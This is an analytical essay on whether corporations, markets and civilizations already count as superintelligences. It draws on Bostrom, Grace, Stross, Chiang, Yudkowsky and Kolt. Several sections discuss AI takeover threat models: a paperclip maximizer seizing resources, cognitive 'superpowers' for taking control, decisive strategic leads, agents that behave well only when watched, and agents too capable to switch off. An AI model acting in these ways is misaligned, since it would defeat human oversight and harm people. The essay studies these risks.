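# Whether corporations, markets and civilizations already count as superintelligences

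## What the claim says and what would count as superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most people who use the word mean a future machine, but some writers apply it to existing corporations, markets, and human civilization as a whole. Their argument is based on collective intelligence, the problem-solving ability of a group taken as one system. If a group can outdo any single person by a wide enough margin, they argue, then superintelligence has existed for centuries and people already have some experience of living with it. Critics reply that these groups lack what makes superintelligence worth a separate word, because large organizations think slowly, rarely pursue one goal, and have little power to redesign themselves.

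The claim comes in three versions. The first is about firms. A corporation has managers, records, a budget and something like a goal, so it somewhat resembles a single agent. Some writers describe it as a slow AI, an artificial optimizer that runs on people and procedures instead of computers. An optimizer is a system that steers outcomes toward some measure, whether or not it has beliefs or wishes. The second version is about markets, where nobody is in charge. Buyers and sellers each act on what they know, and the resulting prices combine more information than any one trader has. The third and broadest version is about civilization, meaning all the tools, sciences and institutions that people have built up over generations. Each version needs its own evidence, because these systems can have different abilities. A market, for example, could be superb at forecasting but useless at designing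 a bicycle.

Whether institutions count as superintelligences matters to people who worry about AI. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, treats institutions as historical cases in which people created, and tried to control, intelligences that routinely outperform individuals. If the comparison holds, the history of those attempts is evidence about which controls work. Whether it holds depends heavily on what a group must outperform to count as a superintelligence.

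In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good set an early standard by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the idea. Good compares the machine with only one person at a time, but across every intellectual activity, so a company that outthinks everyone at logistics but can't write a decent poem doesn't meet his standard.

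Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used nearly the same standard and explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The point about intellects is weak as stated, because the same definition lets an ensemble of networked computers qualify, so having many parts can't be what disqualifies a company. The point about conversation is stronger, because even if a company puts a spokesperson on the phone, the caller gets one employee's intelligence plus whatever briefing the company prepared.

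### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

By 2014 Bostrom had included groups in his account of superintelligence. Chapter 3 of his book divides superintelligence into three forms. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book that year, summarized them in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves with more members or better organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, and Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals.

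Groups do best on parallel tasks, which different workers can split into parts and do at the same time. They struggle with serial tasks, in which each step needs the result of the step before. Some made-up numbers show how large the difference gets. Suppose a project needs $S$ hours of serial work and $P$ hours of parallel work. With $N$ equally good workers and no time lost on communication, it takes

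$$T = S + \frac{P}{N}$$

hours. For $S = 1{,}000$ and $P = 9{,}000$, ten workers need 1,900 hours and ten thousand workers need about 1,001. One mind that runs at ten times human speed needs 1,000. So a tenfold gain in speed does slightly better than a ten-thousandfold gain in staff, and that is before the staff hold any meetings.

*Superintelligence 5* makes the more general point that a speed intelligence can probably do at least as well as a comparable collective intelligence at any task. Grace herself offers the counterexample that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. She doesn't count this as a virtue of collectives in general, since one fast mind could also try varied approaches at different times.

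AISafety.info's short introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* considers the speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence and concludes that corporations qualify only in a limited sense. They come closest to the collective form because they can do work that splits into many human-sized pieces, such as designing all the components in a phone or running thousands of coffee shops at once. They do not qualify for the speed form, because no number of employees can program an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. The article's example for quality is general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have.

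Bostrom's forms of superintelligence differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks they are good at themselves. Their indirect reach is the same, because each form could eventually produce the others. If ordinary humans can also build a superintelligence one day, then humanity already has that indirect reach. This makes indirect reach useless for sorting existing groups, and it is a problem for anyone who defines superintelligence by comparison with what people can do.

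### The threshold for groups

Bostrom set a separate standard for groups. As restated in *Collective superintelligence*, an EA Forum reference entry based on his book, it requires that the system's overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system, where "current" means the early twenty-first century. The wording alone excludes every firm, market and civilization of that period, because each is one of the systems it would have to outperform.

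Bostrom allows that present-day humanity could count as approaching superintelligence if the baseline were earlier, such as the hunter-gatherers of the Pleistocene ice ages. According to the opening chapter of his book, human productive capacity in early prehistory took about a million years to grow enough to sustain one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and the present world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. Output also depends on land, machines and the number of people, so these figures measure how much more humanity can do and only indirectly how much better it thinks.

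In the group's discussion, Grace found it strange that superintelligence usually means greatly outperforming a human in virtually all domains, whereas for collectives it seems to mean greatly outperforming today's collectives. She thought it would be hard for the concept to play an interesting role in reasoning if the threshold differed between kinds of entity or changed over time. Her objection also suggests that anyone who expects something special to happen once AI reaches a certain level of intelligence should, on the face of it, expect something similar when organizations reach that level. Setting a higher threshold for organizations postpones the question of whether this would happen without answering it.

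Another participant replied that the definitions are rough and that Bostrom's real concern is that people might build something other than humanity that could vastly outperform the entire human race at arbitrary tasks. It then matters very little whether Walmart or South Korea technically qualifies as a superintelligence. Both have more generality and more power to steer outcomes than any living person, but neither looks likely to become invincible against its rivals or to improve itself explosively. The participant added that Bostrom wouldn't particularly care if somebody in 2100 built an AI that was far more intelligent than the people of 2014 but far less intelligent than the people of 2100.

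Other chapters of the book fit this reply. *Superintelligence 6* describes a growth curve on which machine intelligence passes the level of one human, then the level at which a single system is as capable as all of human civilization, and only then reaches "strong superintelligence". *Superintelligence 8* covers the cognitive "superpowers" that might let an AI take control of the world, such as hacking, strategizing and technology research. Bostrom counts them as super only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. So his argument depends on comparing the AI with everyone else alive at the time. But the reply sets aside the threshold tied to a particular date, which suggests that Grace was largely right about the definition, and it doesn't explain why organizations have not improved themselves explosively.

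Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define superintelligence by comparison with large organizations. Their paper, *From AGI to ASI*, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They set the bar this high because a single ASI may consist of millions of instances that interact with the world in parallel, and they wanted to avoid having to distinguish precisely between an individual and a collective. They measure a collective's performance by the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal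 size.

They don't claim that the line is sharp. They picture intelligence as a continuum and ground the picture in the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. In its standard form the score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore carry more weight. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not use it literally. It is still instructive for groups, because $\pi$ can be any rule that turns observations into actions. A person follows some such rule, and a firm does too if one is willing to treat its inputs and outputs as those of a single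 agent. On a scale like this a firm has a position, and calling it superintelligent or not comes down to where one draws the line.

This definition also has a moving target, because better technology and textbooks make people more capable and so raise any standard relative to humans. In the extreme case, humans could reach ASI level on any task by first inventing an ASI and then using it to solve the task, which is another case of indirect reach. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the baseline. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level humans who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of that size is about as big as a whole specialized research field or a large corporation. Genewein and colleagues also considered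 calling a system an ASI if a large group of humans adds virtually nothing to its performance, but they rejected this definition because it would set the bar even higher and invite the mistaken conclusion that humans had become obsolete.

This standard compares a system to something close to a large corporation, but an idealized one, since no real corporation gets tens of thousands of experts to work smoothly on a single problem. The word "artificial" arguably excludes human groups anyway. But unlike Bostrom's baseline, the 2010 baseline doesn't exclude present-day groups by its wording. A company with 2026 software might well beat its 2010 counterpart at a fair number of tasks, but beating it at virtually all of them in a tenth of the time looks far out of reach unless AI does most of the work.

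### One firm against four yardsticks

Take a large maker of smartphones and ask how intelligent it is.

The phone maker easily outperforms one person at most of what it does. In a single week it designs thousands of components, writes the software and bargains with suppliers on several continents. An AI Impacts article lists reasons to expect this advantage: groups get through more work, and their members specialize, teach one another and catch each other's errors. The experiments it cites mostly point the same way. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems substantially more often than individuals did. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups did better than individuals at completing limericks and solving crosswords, though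 not at making crosswords. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups did better than individuals at a version of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. Small groups solving small puzzles are weak evidence about a company with a hundred thousand employees. Still, few people would doubt that the phone maker is superhuman over a wide range of tasks, even if it can't hold a conversation.

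A firm's lead shrinks when it is compared with its own best member. The firm still does far more work than any employee, but on a single hard problem in antenna design, it may be only as good as its best antenna engineer, or worse if her manager overrules her. The Einstein example is relevant here, but it is slightly unfair to groups because it leaves Einstein out of the group. A firm that employs Einstein can do what Einstein can, so long as the others recognize what he has found and act on it. That depends on how the firm is organized, and there is some evidence that organization matters more than star members. A 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, also in the AI Impacts survey, found that groups' scores on different tasks correlated, and that the correlation had more to do with members' ability to coordinate than with their average or maximum intelligence.

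The phone maker is merely good compared with other firms. A few rivals make comparable phones, and if it tried to run hotels or develop vaccines, ordinary specialists would beat it. It does not vastly outperform other organizations across many general domains.

Against all humanity it has no chance. The firm depends on the rest of the world for minerals, machine tools and trained graduates, and without them it couldn't make its own phone. (Strictly, the comparison has to be with the rest of humanity, because humanity with the firm included can do anything that the firm can.)

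The same company in the same year can therefore be superhuman, about as clever as its cleverest engineer, unremarkable, or negligible, depending on what it is compared with. The right comparison depends on the question. We should compare the company with one person if we want to know whether a customer can hold her own against it, and with the rest of humanity if we want to know whether a single system could override everyone else. Much of the disagreement over corporations seems to come from people who show that a company outperforms a person and then conclude that it is dangerous in the way that something able to outperform humanity would be.

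### Five features that can come apart

To judge whether a group is superintelligent, we need to know both what it has to beat and in what respects it has to be better. At least five respects matter: breadth, quality, speed, unity of goal and self-modification. Real groups tend to have some and lack others, so we can learn about different ones from a chess match, a stock market and a textile mill.

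Breadth is the range of domains in which a group performs well. A market may price tin better than any expert but be useless in medicine.

Quality, which is harder to define, concerns whether a group can reach thoughts that no member could have reached alone, however long they worked. Bostrom (2009) remarks in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, that every invention, philosophical idea and scientific theory so far has passed through the human intellect. Even so, a group's best idea may be better than any a single member could have, because a large design can be good in ways that no one person grasps as a whole. Finding out how often this happens requires looking at particular cases.

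It is easy to mistake the speed of an organization's members for the speed of the organization itself. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as any individual could. The company did its problem-solving earlier, when it developed the procedures and incentives that put an alert employee there, and that work may have taken months or years.

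Unity of goal is the degree to which a group's parts steer toward the same outcome. The strongest case is a group agent, an organized group that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. A firm's owners may want profit while its departments want bigger budgets and its staff want shorter hours, and a market has no obvious goal. Bostrom notes that copies of one program could have well-aligned goals simply because they are copies. This is part of why large collectives of AI agents, one of the four pathways to ASI in Genewein and colleagues, might not resemble human organizations much.

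Self-modification is a system's redesign of the processes by which it thinks and decides. It is the feature behind the fear of an intelligence explosion, a process in which a system's improvements to itself make further improvements come faster and faster. In chapter 4 Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio,

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

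where optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. He rates the recalcitrance of organizations as high. People already spend a vast amount of effort on improving them, and the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year.

Grace applied the idea to Google in *Superintelligence 6*. Suppose Google makes its search 10 percent faster, and its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. The improvement saves 0.05 percent of their time, so the next one arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This is self-improvement, but it is far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. If Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and planned their meals, a 10 percent gain in all of them at once might make the staff nearly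 10 percent more productive, and the feedback would become noticeable. A firm can therefore redesign itself constantly without coming close to an explosion, because the strength of the feedback depends on how much of the firm's output goes back into its ability to think.

### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

Two further notions make quality easier to test by replacing the vague question "How smart is this system?" with "Could a particular observer do better?"

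A system has epistemic efficiency, relative to you, if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates are wrong. In symbols, if the system's estimate of some quantity $X$ is $P$, then after you learn $P$ your own best estimate is also $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{you}}[X \mid P] = P$$

A superintelligence's estimate can still be badly off. We shouldn't expect it to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, for example. But if you could tell in advance that its figure would be 10 percent too high, it could follow the same reasoning and correct the figure before you did. The closest human example is the short-term price of heavily traded shares. Share prices sometimes crash, but a person who believes he can reliably predict 10 percent moves in S&P 500 companies a month ahead is almost certainly wrong.

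A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot find a better strategy for achieving its goals than the one it follows. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so when one of its moves looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that she has missed something.

Having one kind of efficiency doesn't imply having the other. A stock market may come close to epistemic efficiency within its own field, but instrumental efficiency doesn't apply to it, because prices are estimates and do not directly select among plans. A comment under the AI Impacts article gives the example that nobody has worked out how to spend a hundred million dollars on a liquid asset market and have it design a nuclear reactor that no human could improve on.

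The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that corporations have neither kind of efficiency and so are not superintelligences. In a reply under the same AI Impacts article, another commenter accepts that no existing corporation is instrumentally efficient relative to the best other human institutions, such as markets, which aggregate the intelligence of many more people. But both kinds of efficiency are relative to an observer, so a corporation might be efficient relative to one customer or a small town but not relative to its competitors. If so, there may be historical cases in which people tried to constrain an institution that would later outmatch them, and those cases could be worth studying even if no corporation has ever outmatched everyone.

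## The corporation as a slow artificial intelligence

Corporations may fail both tests of efficiency and still resemble an AI in their structure and goals. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hacker congress in Germany in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AI's" and so dated the development of artificial intelligence to somewhere between 1553 and 1844.

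Stross argued that corporations are artificial agents that people have lived with for centuries, so their record is a better guide to AI than speculation about a singularity, a runaway period of machine self-improvement. He never called them superintelligent. He thought belief in the singularity was essentially religious, and he saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI. His argument about corporations doesn't depend on that last judgment, which now looks wrong. *Superintelligence and Law*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), starts from programs that already pursue complex goals on their own, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

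### What makes a corporation artificial, and what it maximizes

A corporation is artificial in that the law creates it. Stross quotes Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the late eighteenth century and defined a corporation as a collection of individuals united into one body, with "perpetual succession under an artificial form" and the capacity to act in several respects as an individual. Stross asked his audience whether that sounded like a piece of software. Before 1844, founding a company in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament. The Joint Stock Companies Act of that year let people register a company for a fee, which then became a legal person separate from its members.

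In Stross's account, the people inside a corporation are replaceable. A firm keeps an employee only as long as she does her task more efficiently than software would, and it can swap her for another employee much as a body replaces its cells. Even a chief executive can be removed if he damages the firm. When a listener asked whether he meant the comparison literally, Stross answered "almost literally" and likened a company to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Stross doesn't see much difference between software and human rule-followers turning the box's inputs into outputs. At least one difference is that an employee can usually understand what she is asked and object to it, while Searle's rule-follower can't read the questions.

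To describe the goal, Stross borrows the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself to pursue this aim but cannot change the aim, so it eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, even if that harms the people who gave it the task. It needs no malice to do this, because more metal, energy and computing power would all yield more paperclips, so a harmless-sounding goal gives it a reason to seize them.

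Stross applies the idea to the companies of Elon Musk, who had warned of such an AI. He says Tesla is a battery maximizer and SpaceX an orbital payload maximizer, but beneath these overt goals both are built to maximize the return to shareholders. Soon after, he says all firms share the hidden goal of revenue. By the end of the argument, he has given firms several goals at once: the overt goal, profit, expansion into new markets, and whatever the person in charge wants.

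These targets can pull a firm in different directions. Suppose a firm can sell $100 - p$ units of a product at price $p$, and each unit costs 40 to make. Its revenue and profit are

$$R(p) = p\,(100 - p), \qquad \Pi(p) = (p - 40)(100 - p).$$

Revenue peaks at a price of 50, where the firm takes in 2,500 and keeps 500. Profit peaks at a price of 70, where it takes in 2,100 but keeps 900. So we can predict very little from knowing that a firm is a maximizer until someone specifies what it maximizes.

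Stross's comparison supports a weaker claim than the one he makes. He says that revenue is as vital to firms as breathing is to mammals, because a firm that makes no money goes bust or is absorbed by a bigger one. But mammals don't maximize breathing, and once they have enough air they do other things. A firm that only has to earn enough to survive can indulge a founder's obsessions or keep its managers comfortable, while a true maximizer can't. Evidence from shops and mills bears on which description fits actual firms better.

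### What the history of companies predicts

Stross's main historical example is the car industry. Mass motoring requires petrol stations, pipelines and access to oil fields, and it benefits from laws against jaywalking and towns laid out for drivers. So car companies hire lobbyists and, when they can get away with it, pay bribes. Together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses, they form what Stross calls a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem". He cites a World Health Organization figure of about 1.25 million deaths a year in car accidents. Stross treats these deaths as side effects of the drive to sell more cars, which can occur without anyone in the industry wanting them.

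Regulation is the usual restraint, and Stross credits it with making cars much safer, but he describes two ways it fails. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency that oversees it, often because only insiders understand the technology well enough to regulate it. His example is Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer who later headed the American communications regulator. Regulatory lag happens when technology changes faster than the rules. The European Union's cookie notices might have helped in the mid-1990s but didn't appear until 2011, and Uber was eight years old when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

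Stross therefore predicted that AI would serve the revenue models of the firms that deploy it. Advertising pays for much of the web, so the software learns to hold people's attention, using outrage if that works best. He expected propaganda aimed at individual voters, convincing fake video, apps designed to be addictive, and games that reward players for mob violence.

These forecasts assume only that a tool tends to serve whoever owns it, so they don't require a firm to be an AI. Predicting how an AI would behave if it no longer answered to an owner would depend more on the analogy. The history of companies is much less informative about that case, because every company in it relied on people to operate.

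### Earlier and later versions of the idea

The comparison is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes opens *Leviathan* (1651) by suggesting that automata, machines that move themselves by springs and wheels as a watch does, have an artificial life. He likens the heart to a spring and the nerves to strings (Standard Ebooks text). He then says that human art can imitate man too, and that the result is the state, an artificial man. According to LitCharts' guide to *Leviathan*, the sovereign is the soul of this artificial man, the magistrates are its joints, and the power to reward and punish serves as its nerves. Rewards and punishments move officials, though, only because officials are people with something to gain or lose.

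Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to the modern argument. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he warns against handing decisions to machines without knowing the principles on which they act. He illustrates the danger with a story about a father who wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as consolation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener says that a machine that can't learn will be just as literal-minded, and that one that can learn need not decide as we would have.

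Wiener then extends the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", such as bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. In his view, an organization becomes a machine when it uses its members as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings. He also recalls Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines that cannot act by themselves conquer mankind by using people as their organs, though Wiener considered this a figure of speech. Much of the later dispute is about how often organizations use their members in the way Wiener describes.

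Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published his version in the same month as Stross's talk. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and keeps redesigning itself to pick more, which is similar to the paperclip maximizer. Chiang says the notion of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on abstruse theorems. But Silicon Valley imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism", he writes in a passage quoted in the discussion thread *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017). He attributes this to technology billionaires, who "have unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

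Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, reads Chiang's argument as one from projection, the habit of attributing to others what one would rather not notice in oneself. Even if the diagnosis is right, it explains why some people hold a belief without showing whether the belief is true. It also doesn't explain everyone who holds the belief, since Wiener, a mathematics professor, was worrying about literal-minded machines in 1950.

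Chiang's second argument doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. The blog post *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley* highlights the claim that machines that lack insight already exist, and "we just call them corporations". Insight here means the ability to question whether a goal is worth pursuing. Chiang finds it ironic that people want to make future AI friendly when society has failed to teach corporations any ethics.

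*I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an essay from Edge, an online salon for scientists, starts from nearly the same picture but reaches an optimistic conclusion. It describes corporations as "sociopaths" that have done great damage and great good, mostly within the law. It doesn't claim that any existing firm is superintelligent. It predicts that boards of directors, which already delegate a lot, will delegate more and more to computers until machines run the firms. According to the essay, the first superhuman machines will be expensive and use a great deal of electricity, so they will have to earn money to survive. It expects them to do this as firms do now, by selling people things they want.

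David Runciman, a political scientist at Cambridge, applies the comparison to states as much as to firms in *The Handover* (2023). According to Publishers Weekly's review, he argues that since the seventeenth century modern states and corporations have combined ordinary people into "artificial persons" with superhuman capacities, which pursue projects that outlive any human and process more data than an individual could. Kirkus Reviews quotes his qualification that they are "both like and unlike AIs". The New Statesman (2023) complained that his "on the one hand, on the other" manner comes across as evasive. Whether or not that is fair, his qualification isn't much use until someone works out which likenesses matter.

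### The parts compared

An AI agent has a goal, some way of observing the world, a memory and some means of acting. A corporation has a rough counterpart for each.

The corporation's goal is the hardest part to identify. A chess program's objective is a formula that a programmer can point to, but an observer has to piece together a firm's objective from its charter, budget, bonus scheme and what its managers say to one another, and these may well conflict.

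Sales figures, market research, customer complaints and web tracking serve as a corporation's sensors. The information passes through employees who may want their own department to look good, so senior managers can have a less accurate picture than the staff who serve customers.

A corporation's memory consists of its files, contracts and written procedures, along with what its staff know. The written records outlast any employee, but the memory as a whole is hard to copy. A firm that opens a second office has to train people, while software can duplicate everything it has learned in the time it takes to copy a file.

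A corporation's actuators, the parts that act on the world, are its employees, contractors, machinery and money. Lobbyists are actuators too, since they let a firm change the rules it operates under. AI agents can also hire people, which narrows the difference between corporations and software. Kolt mentions platforms that already offer AI agents human helpers for tasks in the physical world.

A corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Kolt notes that AI agents have no such status, which is one reason they might need a human to go to court for them.

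It is less clear how long corporations last. Kyd's "perpetual succession" means that a corporation can last indefinitely. But Stross says that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20. He gave no source in the talk. If the figures refer to time spent in the index, they don't measure lifespans, because a firm can leave the index and keep operating, either independently or inside the company that bought it. They would still suggest that large firms are not especially good at holding their position, which counts against the view that they are relentless optimizers.

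### Why critics reject the comparison

Yudkowsky's reply, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, grants that corporations, because they consist of people, can plan across many domains, understand the wider world, and model human beings well enough to deceive them. He objects that the same people also limit what a corporation will do.

Employees have purposes of their own, which don't all align, and there are limits to what they will do to keep the firm alive or serve its supposed goal. Yudkowsky observes that corporations sometimes act as though they wish to survive and sometimes as though their executives are lazy. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, has no components with purposes that differ from its own.

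Managers also answer personally to the law and to public opinion. Yudkowsky's example is a corporation that arranges the assassination of a rival's chief executive. Even if the murder were worth a billion dollars to the firm, the manager who ordered it might collect a bonus of a few million and would risk life in prison. The plan could be terrible for everyone with the power to carry it out, however much the firm gained. Much of the law's power over corporations depends on this gap between what the firm gains and what its decision-makers stand to lose.

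Corporations also operate in a multipolar world, where several comparable powers constrain one another. Each faces other firms of its own size, larger alliances, governments, trade partners it depends on, and the public. All of these consist of humans who think as fast as the corporation's own people, and at least as well.

A paperclip maximizer might escape every one of these constraints. Yudkowsky argues that it could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, or enlarge a single mind, whereas a firm has to hire more people and get them to understand one another. It could also think so fast that a two-month lead over the next AI project became decisive. With a large enough lead, it wouldn't have to bargain with anyone. How much of this would happen depends on what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, and nobody knows how high it would be for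 an AI. Firms can't do any of these things, so we can't judge from their history how likely an AI is to do them.

Critics also point out that a firm can use only ideas that somebody in it can think of and somebody in charge can recognize as good. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the firm always picks the best idea. The best idea then averages about 123 with ten people, 138 with a hundred and 149 with a thousand, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Even this example overstates what a firm can do, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers don't always spot the best proposal. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that looked like a mistake to expert commentators. If someone at a Go-playing corporation had suggested that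 move, the senior players would probably have rejected it.

The slowness of corporations also matters more than supporters of the "slow AI" analogy tend to admit. Corporations react slowly enough that governments, which are no quicker, have some chance of keeping up. Stross's examples of regulatory lag show that governments often fail to keep up anyway, which suggests they would struggle more with anything faster.

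### Tobacco companies as a test

Tobacco companies are a good test of the slow-AI account because both its supporters and its critics can cite them as evidence. For decades they sold a product that killed a large share of its regular users, and they publicly disputed the evidence that it did. This is roughly what the slow-AI account predicts. The companies worked to raise a measure that didn't count the harm to smokers, and thousands of ordinary employees did their jobs without anyone having to want smokers dead. If an executive resigned over scruples, the company would hire a replacement.

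Yudkowsky himself cites the tobacco companies as corporations that acted psychopathically toward the outside world, but adds that they still consisted entirely of humans, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors that somehow ends up pressing a button that destroys everyone, including the directors. But most corporations usually don't act in a unified way against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders.

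Both descriptions seem right, and together they show how limited the protection is. Staff can be relied on to refuse when the harm would be sudden, visible and aimed at them or their families. Lung cancer develops slowly and strikes only some smokers, and for a long time people who preferred not to believe that smoking caused it could find reasons not to. Tobacco employees had little reason to refuse for their own sake, and customers had no say in what the companies did. So the people inside a corporation would probably stop it from deliberately causing human extinction, but they can't be relied on to stop it from causing a very large number of deaths.

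Even if no one's conscience had restrained them, the companies would still have been limited by their need for living customers with money. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have this limit because it has no customers.

A sharper test would examine what happens when a firm's management changes. If the firm itself is the optimizer, new managers with different values should leave its conduct much as it was, at least until competitors or shareholders forced them out. They should make a visible difference if the conduct comes from the particular people in charge. Neither Stross nor Yudkowsky offers such a comparison, so the tobacco case can't show whether the firm or its people determines its conduct.

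### Three conclusions drawn from the analogy

The examples show that corporations can do great harm, but to conclude that they are the real danger and that fear of AI is a distraction, one also has to show that superintelligent AI would be harmless or is very unlikely. Some people do draw that conclusion, and Chiang comes close when he says that designing friendly AI is simply more fun to think about than regulating industry. Yudkowsky objects that people who use the analogy this way tend to skip the part about AI. The two dangers don't compete, and if firms neglect whatever their revenue doesn't measure, that is a reason to worry about the AI they build. Stross himself thought that existing restraints would work even worse against "true AIs" than they do against companies.

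Others conclude that superintelligence will be no worse than corporations have been, because people got rich alongside corporations and could do so again. The Edge essay argues a version of this, expecting a world of machine-run firms to be much like the present one but with cheaper goods and more leisure. Yudkowsky classes such reasoning as "precedented therefore harmless". It assumes that whatever made corporations tolerable would still be there, and that assumption needs support. Corporations have human staff who refuse some orders, managers who fear prison, rivals of equal ability, and a pace that people can follow. When the Edge essay replaces the board of directors with machines, it removes the managers who fear prison, and in time perhaps the other restraints as well. The essay partly concedes this, saying that machines will be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while". It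 also expects a superintelligence in charge of a government to be far more dangerous, because governments make their own laws.

The most practical conclusion is that the law already has ways to restrain superhuman entities, but this depends on evidence that it has managed to restrain corporations. Kolt, who is willing to call corporations and governments a "human superintelligence", raises the point against his own concern that existing law won't fit AI agents. The law has dealt with systemic harm from such bodies for centuries. It has had to decide what care to expect of a "reasonable corporation" and whether a government can have a guilty mind. But he describes its record on these questions as, "to put it diplomatically, mixed", and Stross's cases of capture and lag are evidence against its success in restraining corporations.

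Even if the premise held, the methods used to restrain corporations might not work on AI agents. The law restrains a firm largely by threatening the people connected with it, through fines that the owners ultimately bear and prison sentences for managers. For AI agents, Kolt considers sanctions such as disabling them, confiscating their assets or destroying them, and he sees three obstacles. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could lose them business. Humans may be unable to switch off an agent that is more capable than they are. And nobody knows whether the threat would deter the agent, because its motives may be very different from those of people and corporations.

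Kolt's alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out that many people follow the law because they accept it as a standard for their own conduct, whether or not anyone is watching. A firm that hires such people gets some of this attitude without having to create it. Developers would have to design it into an AI agent, and they would need a way to tell an agent that accepts the law from one that only behaves well when observed. Kolt regards it as an open question whether they can.

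Another possibility is to rely on states, which are superhuman entities themselves. According to Merion West's review, Runciman's *The Handover* is a plea for liberal democracies to discipline the people who control the new technologies. This could work as long as the state stays stronger than whatever it disciplines and keeps control of its own rules. Kolt doubts that this control is secure. Once the law recognized corporations as persons, some of them became powerful enough to shape the law to their own ends. He warns that AI agents with broad legal rights, including the right to form organizations, could follow a similar path. Officials and judges have already begun to use AI to draft laws and court opinions.

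## Kasparov against the World, a crowd against the best player

In 1999 more than 50,000 people played one game of chess together over the internet against Garry Kasparov, the strongest player in the world. They lost after four months. In Arbital's article on corporations, Yudkowsky cites the game as a sign that organization adds little to strategic skill. He imagines a company the size of Microsoft taking up Go in 2010. It could field its best employee but probably wouldn't play far above that person's level, so it would lose to the world champion. Other writers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Kasparov game, because the crowd came much closer to a draw than most people had expected.

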